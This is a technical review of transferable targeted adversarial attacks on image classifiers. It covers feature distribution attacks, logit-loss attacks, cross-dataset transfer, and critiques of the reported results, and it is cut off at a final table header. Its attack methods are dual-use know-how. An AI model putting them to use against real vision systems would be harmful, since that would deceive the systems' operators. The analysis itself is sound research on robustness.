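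Over all eight pairs, FDA(5)+xent, which combines five layers with the output loss, had success rates between 22.9% (ResNet-50 to MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones) and 77.1% (DenseNet-121 to the closely related DenseNet-201). TMIM never exceeded 5.5%, or 10.0% with the skip-connection method added. FDA(5)+xent was the best version for every pair except ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, where four layers did slightly better. Sharing a design again helped DenseNet but not ResNet. From ResNet-50, the attack succeeded less often on ResNet-152 (51.6%) than on DenseNet-121 (57.9%).

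Inkawhich and colleagues chose the layers using one victim per surrogate, and the choice carried over to the other six surrogate-victim pairs. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, FDA(5)+xent had 3.0 times the success rate of FDA(1) on DenseNet-121, the victim used in the search, and 3.0 to 3.2 times on the other three victims. With DenseNet-121 as the surrogate, the factor was 2.5 on ResNet-50 and 2.2 to 2.3 on the other three. An attacker can therefore tune sets of layers, as well as single layers, on two networks of their own. The experiment did not compare other layer sets on the new victims, so it does not show that these sets were the best ones for them.

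Adding the output loss raised targeted success by 1.7 to 33.5 points and lowered the error rate by 1.0 to 6.1 points across all forty comparisons (eight model pairs, with one to five layers). From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 21% of the errors caused by FDA(1) fell on the target class. Adding the output loss raised this share to 48%, and using five layers as well raised it to 64%. A shift away from the distance term would produce both changes. That term pushes the features away from those of the original picture and causes many errors of every kind, and by the saturation argument, the output loss would direct some of the steps that the distance term otherwise directs.

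These results contradict the prediction that following the surrogate's output more closely should hurt transfer. ResNet-50's output holds information about the target class that other networks share, even though an attack on the output alone hardly transfers after ten steps. One possible explanation for both facts is that an image can satisfy the output loss in many ways, most of them specific to the surrogate, and that the middle-layer classifiers rule out many of those.

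Alternatively, the output loss may make more attacks succeed on the surrogate, while the share of those that also succeed on the victim stays the same. The first FDA paper measured this share for targeted attacks. Comparing it with and without the output loss would separate the two explanations, but the second paper reports only the results on victims.

### Disruption, component by component

To see what each component does, Inkawhich and colleagues compared attacks that used one, two and four layers. They again measured disruption, the rise in the probability that an auxiliary classifier assigns to the target class, at every sampled layer of both networks.

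Adding the second layer, an early one, increased disruption in the early layers of both the surrogate and the victim. Going from two layers to four increased disruption in the later layers but not the early ones, because both added layers are deeper than the second. The output loss increased disruption mainly at the end of both networks, where disruption from the attacks without it had dropped sharply. With DenseNet-121 as surrogate and ResNet-50 as victim, adding the output loss to the single-layer attack made little difference to disruption in the victim until the final three layers, where it increased disruption.

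On the surrogate, much of this is expected because the attack optimises for a higher probability at exactly the layers in the set. The measurements on the victim are more informative because, as Inkawhich and colleagues point out, the attack does not optimise anything there. Changing early features in ResNet-50 also changed early features in DenseNet-121, and the same was true of late features. This supports the idea that the two networks build up class features in a similar order.

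It explains the higher success rates less well. Near the victim's output, an auxiliary classifier has almost the same task as the victim, so measuring higher disruption there is almost the same as measuring the higher success rate again. The early and middle layers avoid this problem, but disruption there was already high with FDA(1), which succeeded only one time in five.

### Several surrogates, or a few queries

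The older way to improve targeted transfer was to attack several surrogates together. Inkawhich and colleagues compared adding a layer to their attack with adding a network to such an ensemble. They started the ensemble with the usual surrogate, added DenseNet-161, ResNet-101, VGG19 and ResNet-34 in that order, and used TMIM to attack the networks' outputs with equal weights. FDA(N)+xent, using one surrogate, had higher targeted success and error rates than the ensemble attack across the eight pairs.

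The ensemble's own gains came in jumps, usually when a network related to the victim was added. Against VGG16 the jump came with VGG19, and against ResNet-50 the largest increases came with ResNet-101 and ResNet-34. Ensemble results can therefore overstate how well the method works when the ensemble happens to include a network similar to the victim, which an attacker cannot count on. The ensemble attacks also ran for only ten steps, so they too are a weak baseline.

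The paper left the combination of the two methods to future work. Inkawhich and colleagues tried it in 2021, running the multi-layer attack on a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 at the same time, without the output loss. They did not test either surrogate alone in that setting, so the gain from combining them is unknown. In their ImageNet tests, they used the same five layers of each network as in 2020 and added VGG16 as a third surrogate, with three layers. However, the $\eta$ values they list for ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 are swapped from 2020, so either one paper has a misprint or the exact value matters little.

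An attacker who can also query the victim does far better. Inkawhich and colleagues used the FDA(5)+xent direction as the starting guess for P-RGF, a method that estimates the victim's gradient from its outputs on slightly altered images. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim, targeted success rose from 57.9% without queries to 70.5% with 100 queries and 92.9% with 2,000. Starting from the TMIM direction gave only 14.9% with 2,000 queries.

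### Images grown from noise

A normal attack may change a photograph only slightly, so the photograph's original subject still influences the result. To remove this influence, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise and ran each attack for 200 steps with no limit on the size of the change. They made 4,000 such images, known as distal adversarial examples, each targeting a random class. Momentum made the results worse here, so the baseline was targeted PGD on the output without it. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the table gives the share of images that the victim assigned to the target class.

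| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA(1)+xent | 46.9% | 30.6% |
| FDA(2)+xent | 58.6% | 38.0% |
| FDA(3)+xent | 64.0% | 44.6% |
| FDA(4)+xent | 65.8% | 48.1% |

Adding layers helped again, with smaller gains each time. With a photograph, a limit of 16/255 and ten steps, FDA(4)+xent had already reached 57.3% on DenseNet-121 and 42.8% on VGG16. Surprisingly, removing the photograph and the limit and allowing 200 steps added only 8.5 and 5.3 points. Most of the remaining failures therefore probably come from differences between what the surrogate and the victim classify as the target class, rather than from the limit on the perturbation.

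The wide lead over targeted PGD depends on a weak baseline. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, repeated the test with the same number of steps and no auxiliary classifiers. Their attack used ordinary cross-entropy on ResNet-50's output, but randomly resized the image and smoothed the gradient at each step. It reached 69.3% on DenseNet-121 and 54.1% on VGG16, higher than FDA(4)+xent on both. They could compare the methods only on images generated from noise, because Inkawhich and colleagues had not released their code.

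The noise-grown images also bear on a disagreement about which features transfer. A reviewer asked Inkawhich and colleagues whether their attack exploits "non-robust" features, patterns that help a network classify pictures but that small perturbations can change. They answered that it probably does, and that it transfers well because it makes better use of the non-robust features that two networks share. Zhao and colleagues saw visible traces of the target class in their unlimited perturbations and concluded that targeted attacks in general transfer through robust features, which people can also recognise. But the features that appear without a limit may not be the ones that work within 16/255, so neither side has settled the question for ordinary attacks.

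### What the reviewers questioned

All three reviews that NeurIPS published of the paper by Inkawhich and colleagues described the method as a direct extension of the first FDA paper. One called the improvements meaningful but unsurprising, since the method only sums existing losses. Inkawhich and colleagues replied that the first paper had shown no way to use several layers, and that doing so had raised success by a factor of two to three.

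The same reviewer objected, more seriously, that the comparison with TMIM was unfair, because TMIM needs only a trained surrogate, while FDA also needs the surrogate's training data. Inkawhich and colleagues answered that ready-made surrogates exist mainly for popular benchmarks, so for most other tasks an attacker would need similar data anyway to train one. This is a reasonable description of real attacks, but the comparison is still unequal, because an attacker with the data could also use it in other ways, such as training more surrogates. The ensemble experiment is the closest to a fair test, and in it FDA beat TMIM on up to five networks.

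The reviewer also asked whether the greedy search was necessary, or whether an attacker could just use the layers before each pooling step. Inkawhich and colleagues replied that the search matters for the best results, but that a sensible choice by hand should not ruin the attack. They offered no experiment on this. A comparison with a few hand-picked or random sets of five layers would have shown how much of the gain comes from the search and how much from using five layers.

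When another reviewer asked how much time the extra layers added, Inkawhich and colleagues said that the attack itself takes hardly any longer with five classifiers than with one, and that the classifiers can all train in parallel. But an attacker who wants to use five layers and have all 1,000 classes available as targets needs 5,000 classifiers per surrogate. If each one trains on its own 512,000 images, that adds up to about 2,000 passes through the ImageNet training set. An attacker interested in only one class, such as fire trucks, needs five classifiers and the equivalent of two passes.

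The reviewer who had objected to the use of training data also asked for a harder test, such as a surrogate and a victim with no classes in common. Inkawhich and colleagues did not run such a test. They replied that it was unclear what a targeted attack would mean in that case, and asked how anyone could use a digit classifier to make a truck look like a goldfish. The reviewers agreed to accept the paper after the reply, and Inkawhich and colleagues took up the problem in their 2021 paper.

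## Attacks between models trained on different data and classes

Every ImageNet result so far comes from a surrogate and a victim trained on the same photographs with the same 1,000 labels, which helps the attacker. If most of the fire trucks in the training set stand on wet streets, both networks may learn to treat wet asphalt as a sign of a fire truck. A perturbation that imitates wet asphalt will then work on both, although it might fail on a network trained on other photographs. The shared labels also help, because both networks learned to separate fire trucks from the same 999 alternatives. FDA has a further advantage because its auxiliary classifiers are trained on the victim's training data. In *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy*, Inkawhich and colleagues warned that such tests may overestimate transfer, and they tested FDA without a shared training set.

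Sharing more training images with the victim does not consistently help the attacker. In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained each network on half of a dataset, varied how many images and classes the surrogate and victim shared, and ran untargeted attacks. On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, which have 100 classes each, success rose with the share of common images, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.82. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.43, which they could not explain. When the networks shared few classes, repeated runs gave very different results, so an attacker could hardly predict the outcome. Their perturbation limit was 0.3, nearly five times 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the pattern may not hold for smaller changes.

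The source of the training images can also matter. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) describes attacks from surrogates trained on Bing images to victims trained on Google images, and the reverse. The direction made almost no difference for classifiers of cats and dogs. For classifiers of men and women, attacks on the Google-trained victims worked better, perhaps because those victims were already less accurate.

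### Three tests built from ImageNet subsets

Inkawhich and colleagues built small datasets by merging ImageNet classes into broader ones. Subsets A and B have 15 classes each. Ten class names appear in both subsets but cover different ImageNet classes in each. For example, the bird class in A contains bramblings, juncos, bulbuls, jays and magpies, while the one in B contains house finches, indigo buntings, robins, chickadees and water ouzels. The two subsets share no photographs.

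The attacks used ResNet-50 surrogates against DenseNet-121 victims, with the usual ten steps and perturbation limit of 16/255. Each cell gives the error rate followed by the targeted success rate, both in per cent.

| Surrogate trained on | Victim trained on | TMIM | FDA(5) | FDA(5)+xent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset A | Subset B | 37.8 / 11.7 | 76.5 / 61.9 | 77.0 / 63.1 |
| All of ImageNet | Subset A | 12.6 / 2.7 | 58.4 / 45.5 | 47.8 / 37.5 |
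| Subset A | All of ImageNet | 29.2 / 0.9 | 58.8 / 12.2 | 59.3 / 12.6 |

The first row shows how much less often the attacks succeed when the surrogate and target share no training images. When the surrogate was also trained on B, FDA(5)+xent reached 78.5% and TMIM 21.4%. Switching the surrogate's data to A reduced FDA's success by about a fifth and TMIM's by almost half. From B to A, FDA lost 28% of its success and TMIM lost 41%. FDA lost a smaller share in both directions, as one would expect if the inner features it attacks depend less on the particular training images.

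This comparison probably understates how much less effective the attacks become when the models are trained on different data. Inkawhich and colleagues took the pictures to attack from the surrogate's own validation set, so a victim trained on B had to recognise kinds of birds it had never seen in training. Its accuracy on A's versions of the shared classes was 88%, compared with 96% on its own. The experiment used only pictures that the victim labelled correctly, but it was probably less sure of them, which would make them easier to attack. TMIM's error rate fits this, since it rose from 33.5% to 37.8% without the shared images. Both subsets also come from ImageNet, so they were collected and labelled in similar ways and differ far less from each other than from a private set of X-ray scans.

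Success was lowest when the surrogate was trained on only 15 classes and the victim on 1,000. Strict scoring is part of the reason. When the attack targeted "dog", it succeeded only if the victim returned one of the five breeds in the surrogate's dog class, although ImageNet has more than 110 breeds. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because a surrogate trained on a third subset, with 20 classes, also raised the error rate, which doesn't depend on which breeds count. The error rate rose from 59.3% to 81.1%, and targeted success from 12.6% to 23.9%. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute the gain to the size of the subset, but its classes were different too. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* reports a related result from commercial image-recognition services, where pretrained surrogates were better for targeted attacks and worse for untargeted ones. Broad training may therefore help a surrogate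 learn what distinguishes a target class.

### Where the output loss does harm

Adding the output loss raised targeted success in every comparison where the surrogate and victim both had 1,000 classes. But it lowered success from 45.5% to 37.5% against the victim trained on subset A, and from 45.5% to 36.3% against a victim trained on B. It also lowered success with any number of layers from one to five.

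Adding the output loss improved FDA(5) by 19 points when the same two architectures both had 1,000 classes, but worsened it by 8 points when the victim's classes changed. The part of the attack that works on inner layers remained effective after the change.

Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the two networks' decision boundaries differ too much for the surrogate's to be useful. Their choice of targets suggests a more specific explanation. The attack targeted "bird" by picking one of its component classes at random, such as junco. The surrogate's softmax compares junco with every other class, and once the image resembles a small bird, most of the remaining loss comes from similar birds. Part of the limited perturbation then goes into separating juncos from bramblings, which makes no difference to a victim that labels both "bird". An auxiliary classifier for juncos also learns to reject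 bramblings, but few of its negative examples are bramblings, so it may be closer to a general bird detector.

This would also explain why the output loss did no harm in the opposite direction. With a surrogate that has 15 broad classes, the output loss pushes an image only toward "bird", a class that covers every bird species, and it added 0.4 points. Different labels alone are therefore not enough to make the output loss harmful, and the surrogate's classes probably have to be finer than the victim's. The settings also differed between the two directions, because Inkawhich and colleagues raised the weight of the output loss tenfold for the 15-class surrogates but did not retune the 1,000-class surrogate for its smaller victims.

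The result supports the claim that middle layers carry shared features, because these layers still helped the attack after a change of labels made the output's contribution harmful. This support is limited because all the photographs in subset A are also in ImageNet. The surrogate had therefore trained on everything the victim had seen, which may explain some of the middle layers' success.

### A later best layer for an easier task

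Before attacking with the 15-class ResNet-50s, Inkawhich and colleagues repeated their greedy search for layers. The best single layer was the first block of the last stage (3,4,6,1), two blocks later than the best layer for the 1,000-class ResNet-50 (3,4,5).

Because the architecture was the same, neither depth nor grid size alone can determine the best layer. The new best layer has a 7 × 7 grid, whereas all the single-layer peaks in the first FDA paper had a 14 × 14 grid. Noise that builds up along the gradient's path through the surrogate cannot fully explain the peak either, because the path's length had not changed. The search used few pictures, so the shift of two blocks could be partly chance. However, the 2021 searches on other 15-class ResNet-50s also selected late blocks, though the 15-class DenseNet-121s showed no clear shift.

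The "middle" layers in the claim about shared features are therefore not at a fixed depth. A network that separates only 15 broad classes may keep general features until later, since it doesn't need late layers to distinguish one kind of sparrow from another. This explanation is plausible, but the opposite shift would have been just as easy to explain, because an easier task might also let a network finish its general processing earlier.

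If later features depend more on the training classes, as hypothesized, the best layer to attack should be closer to the input when the victim was trained on different data from the surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues did not test this. They searched for layers using a surrogate and a victim both trained on A, then used those layers for every attack between A and B.

### Aiming at a class the surrogate lacks

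In all three tests, the surrogate had some version of the target class. Without one, an attacker has no output to raise and no examples for training an auxiliary classifier. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) aimed at a related class instead.

To find it, the attacker sends ordinary pictures from each of the surrogate's classes to the victim and records the labels that come back. The results fill a *class correspondence matrix*, with a row for each surrogate class $i$ and a column for each victim class $j$:

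$$M_{ij} = \frac{\#\{\text{pictures of class } i \text{ that the victim labels } j\}}{\#\{\text{pictures of class } i\}}.$$

The victim has no "none of these" option, so it assigns one of its labels to every picture. If the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is large, the victim often labels pictures of class $i$ as $j$. Class $i$ can then serve as a *proxy class* for target $j$, and the attack proceeds as if the proxy were the target. The attacker therefore needs one round of queries to the victim, using unaltered pictures and recording only the predicted labels. The matrix looked much the same for victims of three architectures, and most of the matches were intuitive enough to guess.

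The experiments used 30 broad classes made by merging ImageNet classes, 15 for the surrogates and 15 for the victims. Test 1 split related classes between them, with lizards, house cats and spaniels going to the surrogates and snakes, big cats and terriers to the victims. In Test 2, which was harder, all the dogs went to the surrogates and all the cats to the victims, for example.

An attack on the snake class in Test 1 goes as follows.

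1. The attacker sends the victim pictures of geckos, iguanas and other lizards. The victim has no lizard class and labels many of them "snake", so lizard becomes the proxy.
2. The attacker trains lizard classifiers at four layers of a ResNet-50 and four layers of a DenseNet-121. The training data of these two surrogates contain no snakes.
3. The attacker takes a picture that the victim labels correctly, for example a monkey. Monkeys are on the victims' side, so the surrogates have not trained on them either.
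4. In the usual ten steps, the attack raises the lizard probability at all eight layers, with the feature-distance term but no output loss.
5. The attacker submits the result, and it counts as a hit if the victim returns "snake".

The attack succeeded on 56.5% of pictures on average across six victim models, ranging from 47.7% on a VGG19 to 70.6% on a DenseNet-169. TMIM reached 12.3% with the same two surrogates and the same proxy. Success depended heavily on the original subject. The attack made the victims classify 84% of the monkey pictures as snakes, but only 32% of the clothing pictures.

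The surrogates could provide only lizard features, but these often sufficed to make the victim classify images as "snake". Features can therefore transfer between networks trained with no images or labels in common. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest this happened because both animals have scaly skin and networks rely heavily on texture, but they did not test this explanation.

### Successes, failures and selection

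The table gives average targeted success over the six victims for some of the pairs.

| Test | Target, with its proxy | TMIM | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog, through spaniel | 13.8% | 69.2% |
| 1 | Large vehicle, through small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| 1 | Beetle, through insect | 8.1% | 32.0% |
| 1 | Clothing, through musical instrument | 8.0% | 8.9% |
| 1 | Beetle, through spider | 2.5% | 5.7% |
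| 1 | Large vehicle, through boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| 2 | Large vehicle, through train | 8.1% | 44.8% |
| 2 | Spider, through insect | 7.0% | 44.4% |
| 2 | Large vehicle, through boat | 3.0% | 6.3% |

The dog result is slightly flattering, since either of the victim's two dog classes counted as a hit.

All of these pairs had strong entries in the correspondence matrix, so strong correspondence was not sufficient. The attack through boats made the victims misclassify 59.9% of the pictures in Test 1, but hardly ever as large vehicles. This may be because a victim without a boat class is forced to choose another label for boats, and may choose "large vehicle" only because its other 14 labels fit even worse. The strong entry would then reflect the lack of a better label, not common features that the attack could exploit.

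Inkawhich and colleagues suppose that strong correspondence is at least necessary, but they did not test this by attacking weakly matched pairs. Such pairs would also have been a useful control, because a victim model may readily assign some labels to any damaged image. Clothing could be one such label, since TMIM and FDA hit it about equally often in Test 1 and TMIM was slightly ahead in Test 2.

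The choice of pairs also limits how far the success rates generalize. The eleven pairs in Test 1 were the strongest of 225 possible combinations in one victim's matrix. They cover only nine of the victims' 15 classes, omitting butterfly, train and computer, among others. Even on these selected pairs, FDA's success rate averaged 32.5%, and it averaged 21.1% on the ten pairs in Test 2. The attack is much more useful to an attacker who can accept any target that works than to one who needs a particular class.

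### From objects to places

The largest test in the 2021 study used victims trained on Places365, a scene dataset. The attack combined three ImageNet networks as surrogates, and the choice of layers was tuned only on ImageNet networks. Inkawhich and colleagues chose 20 promising class pairs from the correspondence matrix. In eight pairs, the class was in both datasets, and in the other twelve, the proxy was only a related class.

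FDA averaged 43.7% with a shared class, ranging from 20.9% for barns to 80.8% for shoe shops, and 26.4% with a related class. The best related pairs used a proxy object usually found in the target scene: mountain tent for campsite (59.5%) and four-poster bed for bedchamber (55.3%). Using geyser as the proxy for hot spring reached only 6.6%, and using beacon for lighthouse reached 12.7%, even though "beacon" and "lighthouse" mean nearly the same thing.

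These rates are still far above chance. If FDA's errors had been spread evenly over the 364 wrong labels, each target's rate would have been below 0.3%. The results suggest that an ImageNet network's inner features for tents or beds have counterparts in a network trained to recognise scenes. They are better evidence of this than the tests on subsets, because the victims were trained on different images and labels, for a different kind of task.

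It is less clear how much of the advantage comes from using inner features. The only baseline, TMIM, averaged under 4% in both groups but ran for just ten iterations, so the gap may reflect slow convergence as well as the choice of layer. The study also left out the output loss and did not report its effect, although the 2020 results suggest it might have weakened the attack.

### Later tests across datasets

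Later papers often call a targeted attack "cross-domain" when only the pictures under attack come from outside the victim's training domain. In *CLIP-Guided Generative Networks for Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2024), the pictures were everyday photographs or comics, but the victim was still an ImageNet network. The attack succeeded less often on these pictures, especially the comics. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a generator, a network that produces a perturbation for any picture in a single pass. The generator could learn from paintings, but it also needed about 1,300 pictures of each target class, which came from ImageNet's training set, the same one used to train the victim.

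*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) covers victim models whose tasks the attacker does not know, but the attacker and victim use the same public encoder, the part of a network that turns images into features. Because they share features by construction, the attack's success is not evidence about attacks between separately trained networks.

In *Breaking Dataset Boundaries*, Gonçalves, Miyazaki and Omachi (2025) present a closer successor to the Places365 test. They argue that earlier cross-domain targeted attacks leaked the victim's data, because the surrogate was trained on the victim's dataset. Their generator is trained only on ImageNet. It takes a source picture and one picture of the target class, and learns to align the directions of their feature maps at a middle layer of the surrogate. At attack time, it can target classes from datasets it was not trained on. They describe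 such attacks as previously possible only in untargeted form, which overlooks the Places365 results. However, their attacker needs only one picture of the target class and no outputs from the victim model.

The victim models had trained on seven other datasets, and the attack's success rate ranged from about 3% to 21%. On a dataset with ten classes, an attack that ignored the target and always produced the same label would average 10%. With a ResNet-50 as surrogate, the method reached 11.8% on CIFAR-10 and 6.7% on STL-10, both ten-class sets of photographs, so it had little or no control over the label there. It reached 19.3% on the house-number digits of SVHN. The clearest successes came on datasets with many similar classes. The method reached 8% to 11% on 200 bird species, where chance is about 0.5%, and 9% to 17% on car models.

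Gonçalves and colleagues also varied the layer, which the 2020 and 2021 studies had not done for victims trained on other data. They trained the generator on each block of an ImageNet ResNet-50 in turn. Blocks with a 14 × 14 grid worked best on ImageNet classes that the generator had not seen and on the bird, aircraft and car datasets. The last stage and the logits did worse, which the researchers attribute to features specific to the training data and classes. On datasets with broader classes, such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the earlier 28 × 28 stage did about as well as the 14 × 14 blocks.

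This is the best evidence so far that the features useful for attacking a victim trained on different data lie in the middle of an ImageNet network. It at most weakly suggests that the best layer moves towards the input when the victim's data change, because that pattern comes from datasets where the attack was mostly weak. The method itself may also favour middle layers, because it compares feature maps position by position, and a 7 × 7 grid has only a quarter as many positions as a 14 × 14 one.

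## The comparison with longer attacks on the output logit

FDA's large lead over attacks on the output comes from comparisons with TMIM, which ran for only ten iterations. Zhao and colleagues argued in *On Success and Simplicity* (2021) that such short runs had made targeted transfer look much harder than it is. Researchers typically stopped at 20 iterations or fewer because they did so for untargeted attacks, which converge quickly. Zhao and colleagues ran their attack for 300 iterations and replaced the cross-entropy with a simpler loss that raises the target class's logit. Their attack needs only the surrogate and the image, and its success rates are comparable to FDA's.

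The tests used 1,000 images released for the NeurIPS 2017 attack contest, each with a target label specified in the dataset. The perturbation limit was 16/255 and the step size was 2/255. The table gives the targeted success of attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 with three losses.

| Loss on the surrogate's output | 20 iterations | 100 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
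| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Poincaré plus triplet | 26.7% | 53.0% | 54.7% |
| Target logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

The three losses are nearly level after 20 iterations and up to 30 points apart after 300. Stopping early can reverse a ranking. When Zhao and colleagues attacked several surrogates together, the Poincaré-plus-triplet loss beat cross-entropy by 56.8% to 51.6% after 20 iterations, but lost by 84.4% to 87.7% after 100. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports a larger reversal. Its method, which also optimises the perturbation on random crops of the picture, reached 6.2% after 20 iterations, against 27.1% for the cross-entropy attack it extends. After 300 iterations, it led by 54.2% to 44.3%.

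A real attacker has little reason to stop early, since 300 iterations took about three seconds per picture on one graphics card. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks commercial models that take both pictures and text, still uses 300 iterations by default because success rose from 69.5% at 100 iterations to 85.5% at 300 and then stopped improving.

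### Random resizing and smoothed gradients

Running TMIM for more iterations would still have left its targeted success poor. Zhao and colleagues tested momentum, gradient smoothing and random resizing separately and together. Targeted success was poor with momentum or gradient smoothing alone, substantially higher with random resizing alone, and highest with all three.

With random resizing, or *input diversity*, each iteration has a fixed probability of resizing the current image to a random size and padding its borders before passing it through the surrogate. The attack then traces the gradient back through the resizing to the original pixels. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the surrogate's filters will help in one iteration and fail in the next, so it adds little to the running total. The patterns that build up raise the target class's logit at many sizes and positions,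 which makes them more likely to work on a network with different filters.

Gradient smoothing, or *translation invariance*, has a similar purpose. Ideally the attack would average the gradients from many slightly shifted copies of the picture, but shifts of up to two pixels in each direction would require 25 passes through the network. If the network responds similarly to a shifted picture, the gradient for that picture is roughly the original gradient, shifted. Averaging the shifted gradients then amounts to blurring a single gradient, which takes one pass and a convolution with a small kernel $W$. Zhao and colleagues suggest that smoothing helps less than resizing because the kernel is fixed, while resizing is random at every iteration.

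Wei and colleagues found evidence that these techniques make perturbations less specific to a single picture. They computed a perturbation for each picture on DenseNet-121 and added it to all the other pictures. Perturbations made with all three techniques caused more of those pictures to be classified as the target class than those made by the plain iterative attack. Perturbations that work on many pictures also seem to work on more networks, though this comparison covers only two methods.

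### Why cross-entropy stalls

Two papers blame the poor results of cross-entropy on its shrinking gradient. With $z_t$ for the target's logit and $p_t$ for its probability, the loss and its derivative are

$$J = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_t} = -(1-p_t).$$

If the target's logit is 10 above that of its only serious rival, $1-p_t$ is about 0.000045, so the gradient has almost vanished. Li, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transferable Targeted Attack*, argued that old gradients then dominate the momentum total and the perturbation stops adapting, which they called "noise curing". They proposed measuring the distance to the target in a Poincaré ball, a curved space inside a unit ball where distances grow without bound towards the surface:

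$$L_{Po} = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right).$$

Here $u$ is the logit vector divided by its L1 norm. The vector $v$ is the one-hot vector for the target class minus a small constant that keeps it just inside the ball. Because $v$ lies near the surface, the gradient grows as the output approaches the target. Li and colleagues added a triplet loss, which penalises the image unless its logits point more towards the target class than towards the true class by a set margin.

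Zhao and colleagues' remedy is much simpler. They drop the softmax and use

$$L_{logit} = -z_t, \qquad \frac{\partial L_{logit}}{\partial z_t} = -1,$$

so the derivative stays constant however confident the surrogate becomes. They thought that the Poincaré loss overcorrects, making the steps so large that the attack overshoots. Its results were certainly uneven. It beat cross-entropy from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 but lost in the other direction, by 14.7% to 19.4%.

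However, gradient size cannot be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues' update normalises each gradient, as TMIM's does, so no loss can make the steps too small or too large. Size matters more in Li and colleagues' own algorithm, which omits the normalisation.

The losses also differ in direction, which normalising does not remove. Writing out the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the picture gives

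$$\nabla J = -(1-p_t)\Big[\nabla z_t - \sum_{i \ne t} q_i \nabla z_i\Big], \qquad q_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_t}.$$

Normalising removes the factor in front, and the weights $q_i$ add up to 1, so the attack raises the target's logit and lowers a weighted average of its rivals' logits. Suppose the target is a junco and the only rivals are a brambling with a logit of 10 and a goldfinch with a logit of 8. The brambling gets 88% of the weight, so much of the perturbation goes into making the bird look less like a brambling to this surrogate, but another network may confuse juncos with something else. The logit loss does not depend on the rivals' logits, so it only makes the picture more like a junco.

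This explanation is an inference from the formulas, but two experiments are consistent with it. The C&W loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, raises the target's logit relative to the highest logit among the other classes. The gradient of its basic form does not vanish, yet it did consistently worse than the logit loss. In Zhao and colleagues' preprint, it was about 20% worse on average with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They also suspected that suppressing other classes hinders the attack.

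The second experiment comes from *Logit Margin Matters*, which kept the cross-entropy but divided all the logits by a "temperature" $T$ first. A higher temperature spreads the weight over more rivals. With $T = 5$ and only the two birds above, the brambling's share falls from 88% to 60%. When $T$ is very large, all 999 rivals count about equally, their contributions nearly cancel, and the attack behaves like the logit attack. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, 300 iterations gave these results:

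| Temperature | 0.5 | 1 (ordinary cross-entropy) | 2 | 5 | 20 | 100 | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted success | 19.5% | 42.7% | 67.7% | 77.8% | 74.3% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Success rises steeply as the pressure spreads over more rival classes. It peaks at a temperature of 5, which suggests that some pressure against rivals helps if it is not concentrated on one or two of them. The best temperature varies between surrogates, though, and for VGG-16 the logit loss did better than a temperature of 5.

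### The direct comparison with FDA

The only direct comparison is a test on images generated from noise, with 200 iterations and no limit on the perturbation. Zhao and colleagues' cross-entropy attack did slightly better than FDA(4)+xent in this test, and they also ran the other two losses. The FDA figures come from Inkawhich and colleagues' paper. The table also includes that paper's targeted PGD baseline, which Zhao and colleagues left out.

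| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD on the output | 10.1% | 6.1% |
| FDA(4)+xent | 65.8% | 48.1% |
| Cross-entropy, with resizing and smoothing | 69.3% | 54.1% |
| Poincaré plus triplet, with resizing and smoothing | 88.1% | 67.8% |
| Target logit, with resizing and smoothing | 84.1% | 74.2% |

The logit attack leads FDA by 18 and 26 points. Ordinary cross-entropy's lead is small enough that differences between the two groups' setups could explain it.

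PGD and the cross-entropy attack use the same loss for the same number of iterations, yet PGD reaches 10.1% on DenseNet-121 and the cross-entropy attack 69.3%. Most of that difference must come from the resizing and smoothing rather than longer runs, which changes how one should read the convergence critique. Four layers of auxiliary classifiers improved on PGD by 56 points, nearly as much as the cross-entropy attack's 59. Both additions may work by ruling out solutions specific to the surrogate, in which case using them together might gain less than the sum of the two.

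Zhao and colleagues also compared the logit attack with the generators of Naseer and colleagues, which, like FDA, need extra training. The generators learn from pictures of the target class, and here both methods were run on the same pictures. With a single ResNet-50 as surrogate at 16/255, the generators did better, reaching 79.6% against 75.9% on DenseNet-121 and 78.6% against 72.5% on VGG16. At 8/255 the logit attack was ahead on DenseNet-121 and level on VGG16. With four ResNets as joint surrogates, it did better in every comparison, for example reaching 92.6% against 63.2% on DenseNet-121 at 8/255. The preprint called the simple attacks "competitive" with those that need training, while the final abstract says that they do even better. For ordinary perturbed photographs and a single surrogate, the preprint's wording fits the evidence better.

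### Reading 72.5% beside 57.9%

The logit attack reached 72.5% on the same two networks where FDA(5)+xent reached 57.9%, but the results are more mixed on the other pairs of networks that both papers tested. The last column shows the strongest combination in *Logit Margin Matters*, which uses a temperature of 5 and also reduces the angle between the picture's final features and the target class's weights.

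| Surrogate to victim | FDA(5)+xent, 10 iterations | Logit, 20 iterations | Logit, 300 iterations | Temperature and angle, 300 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
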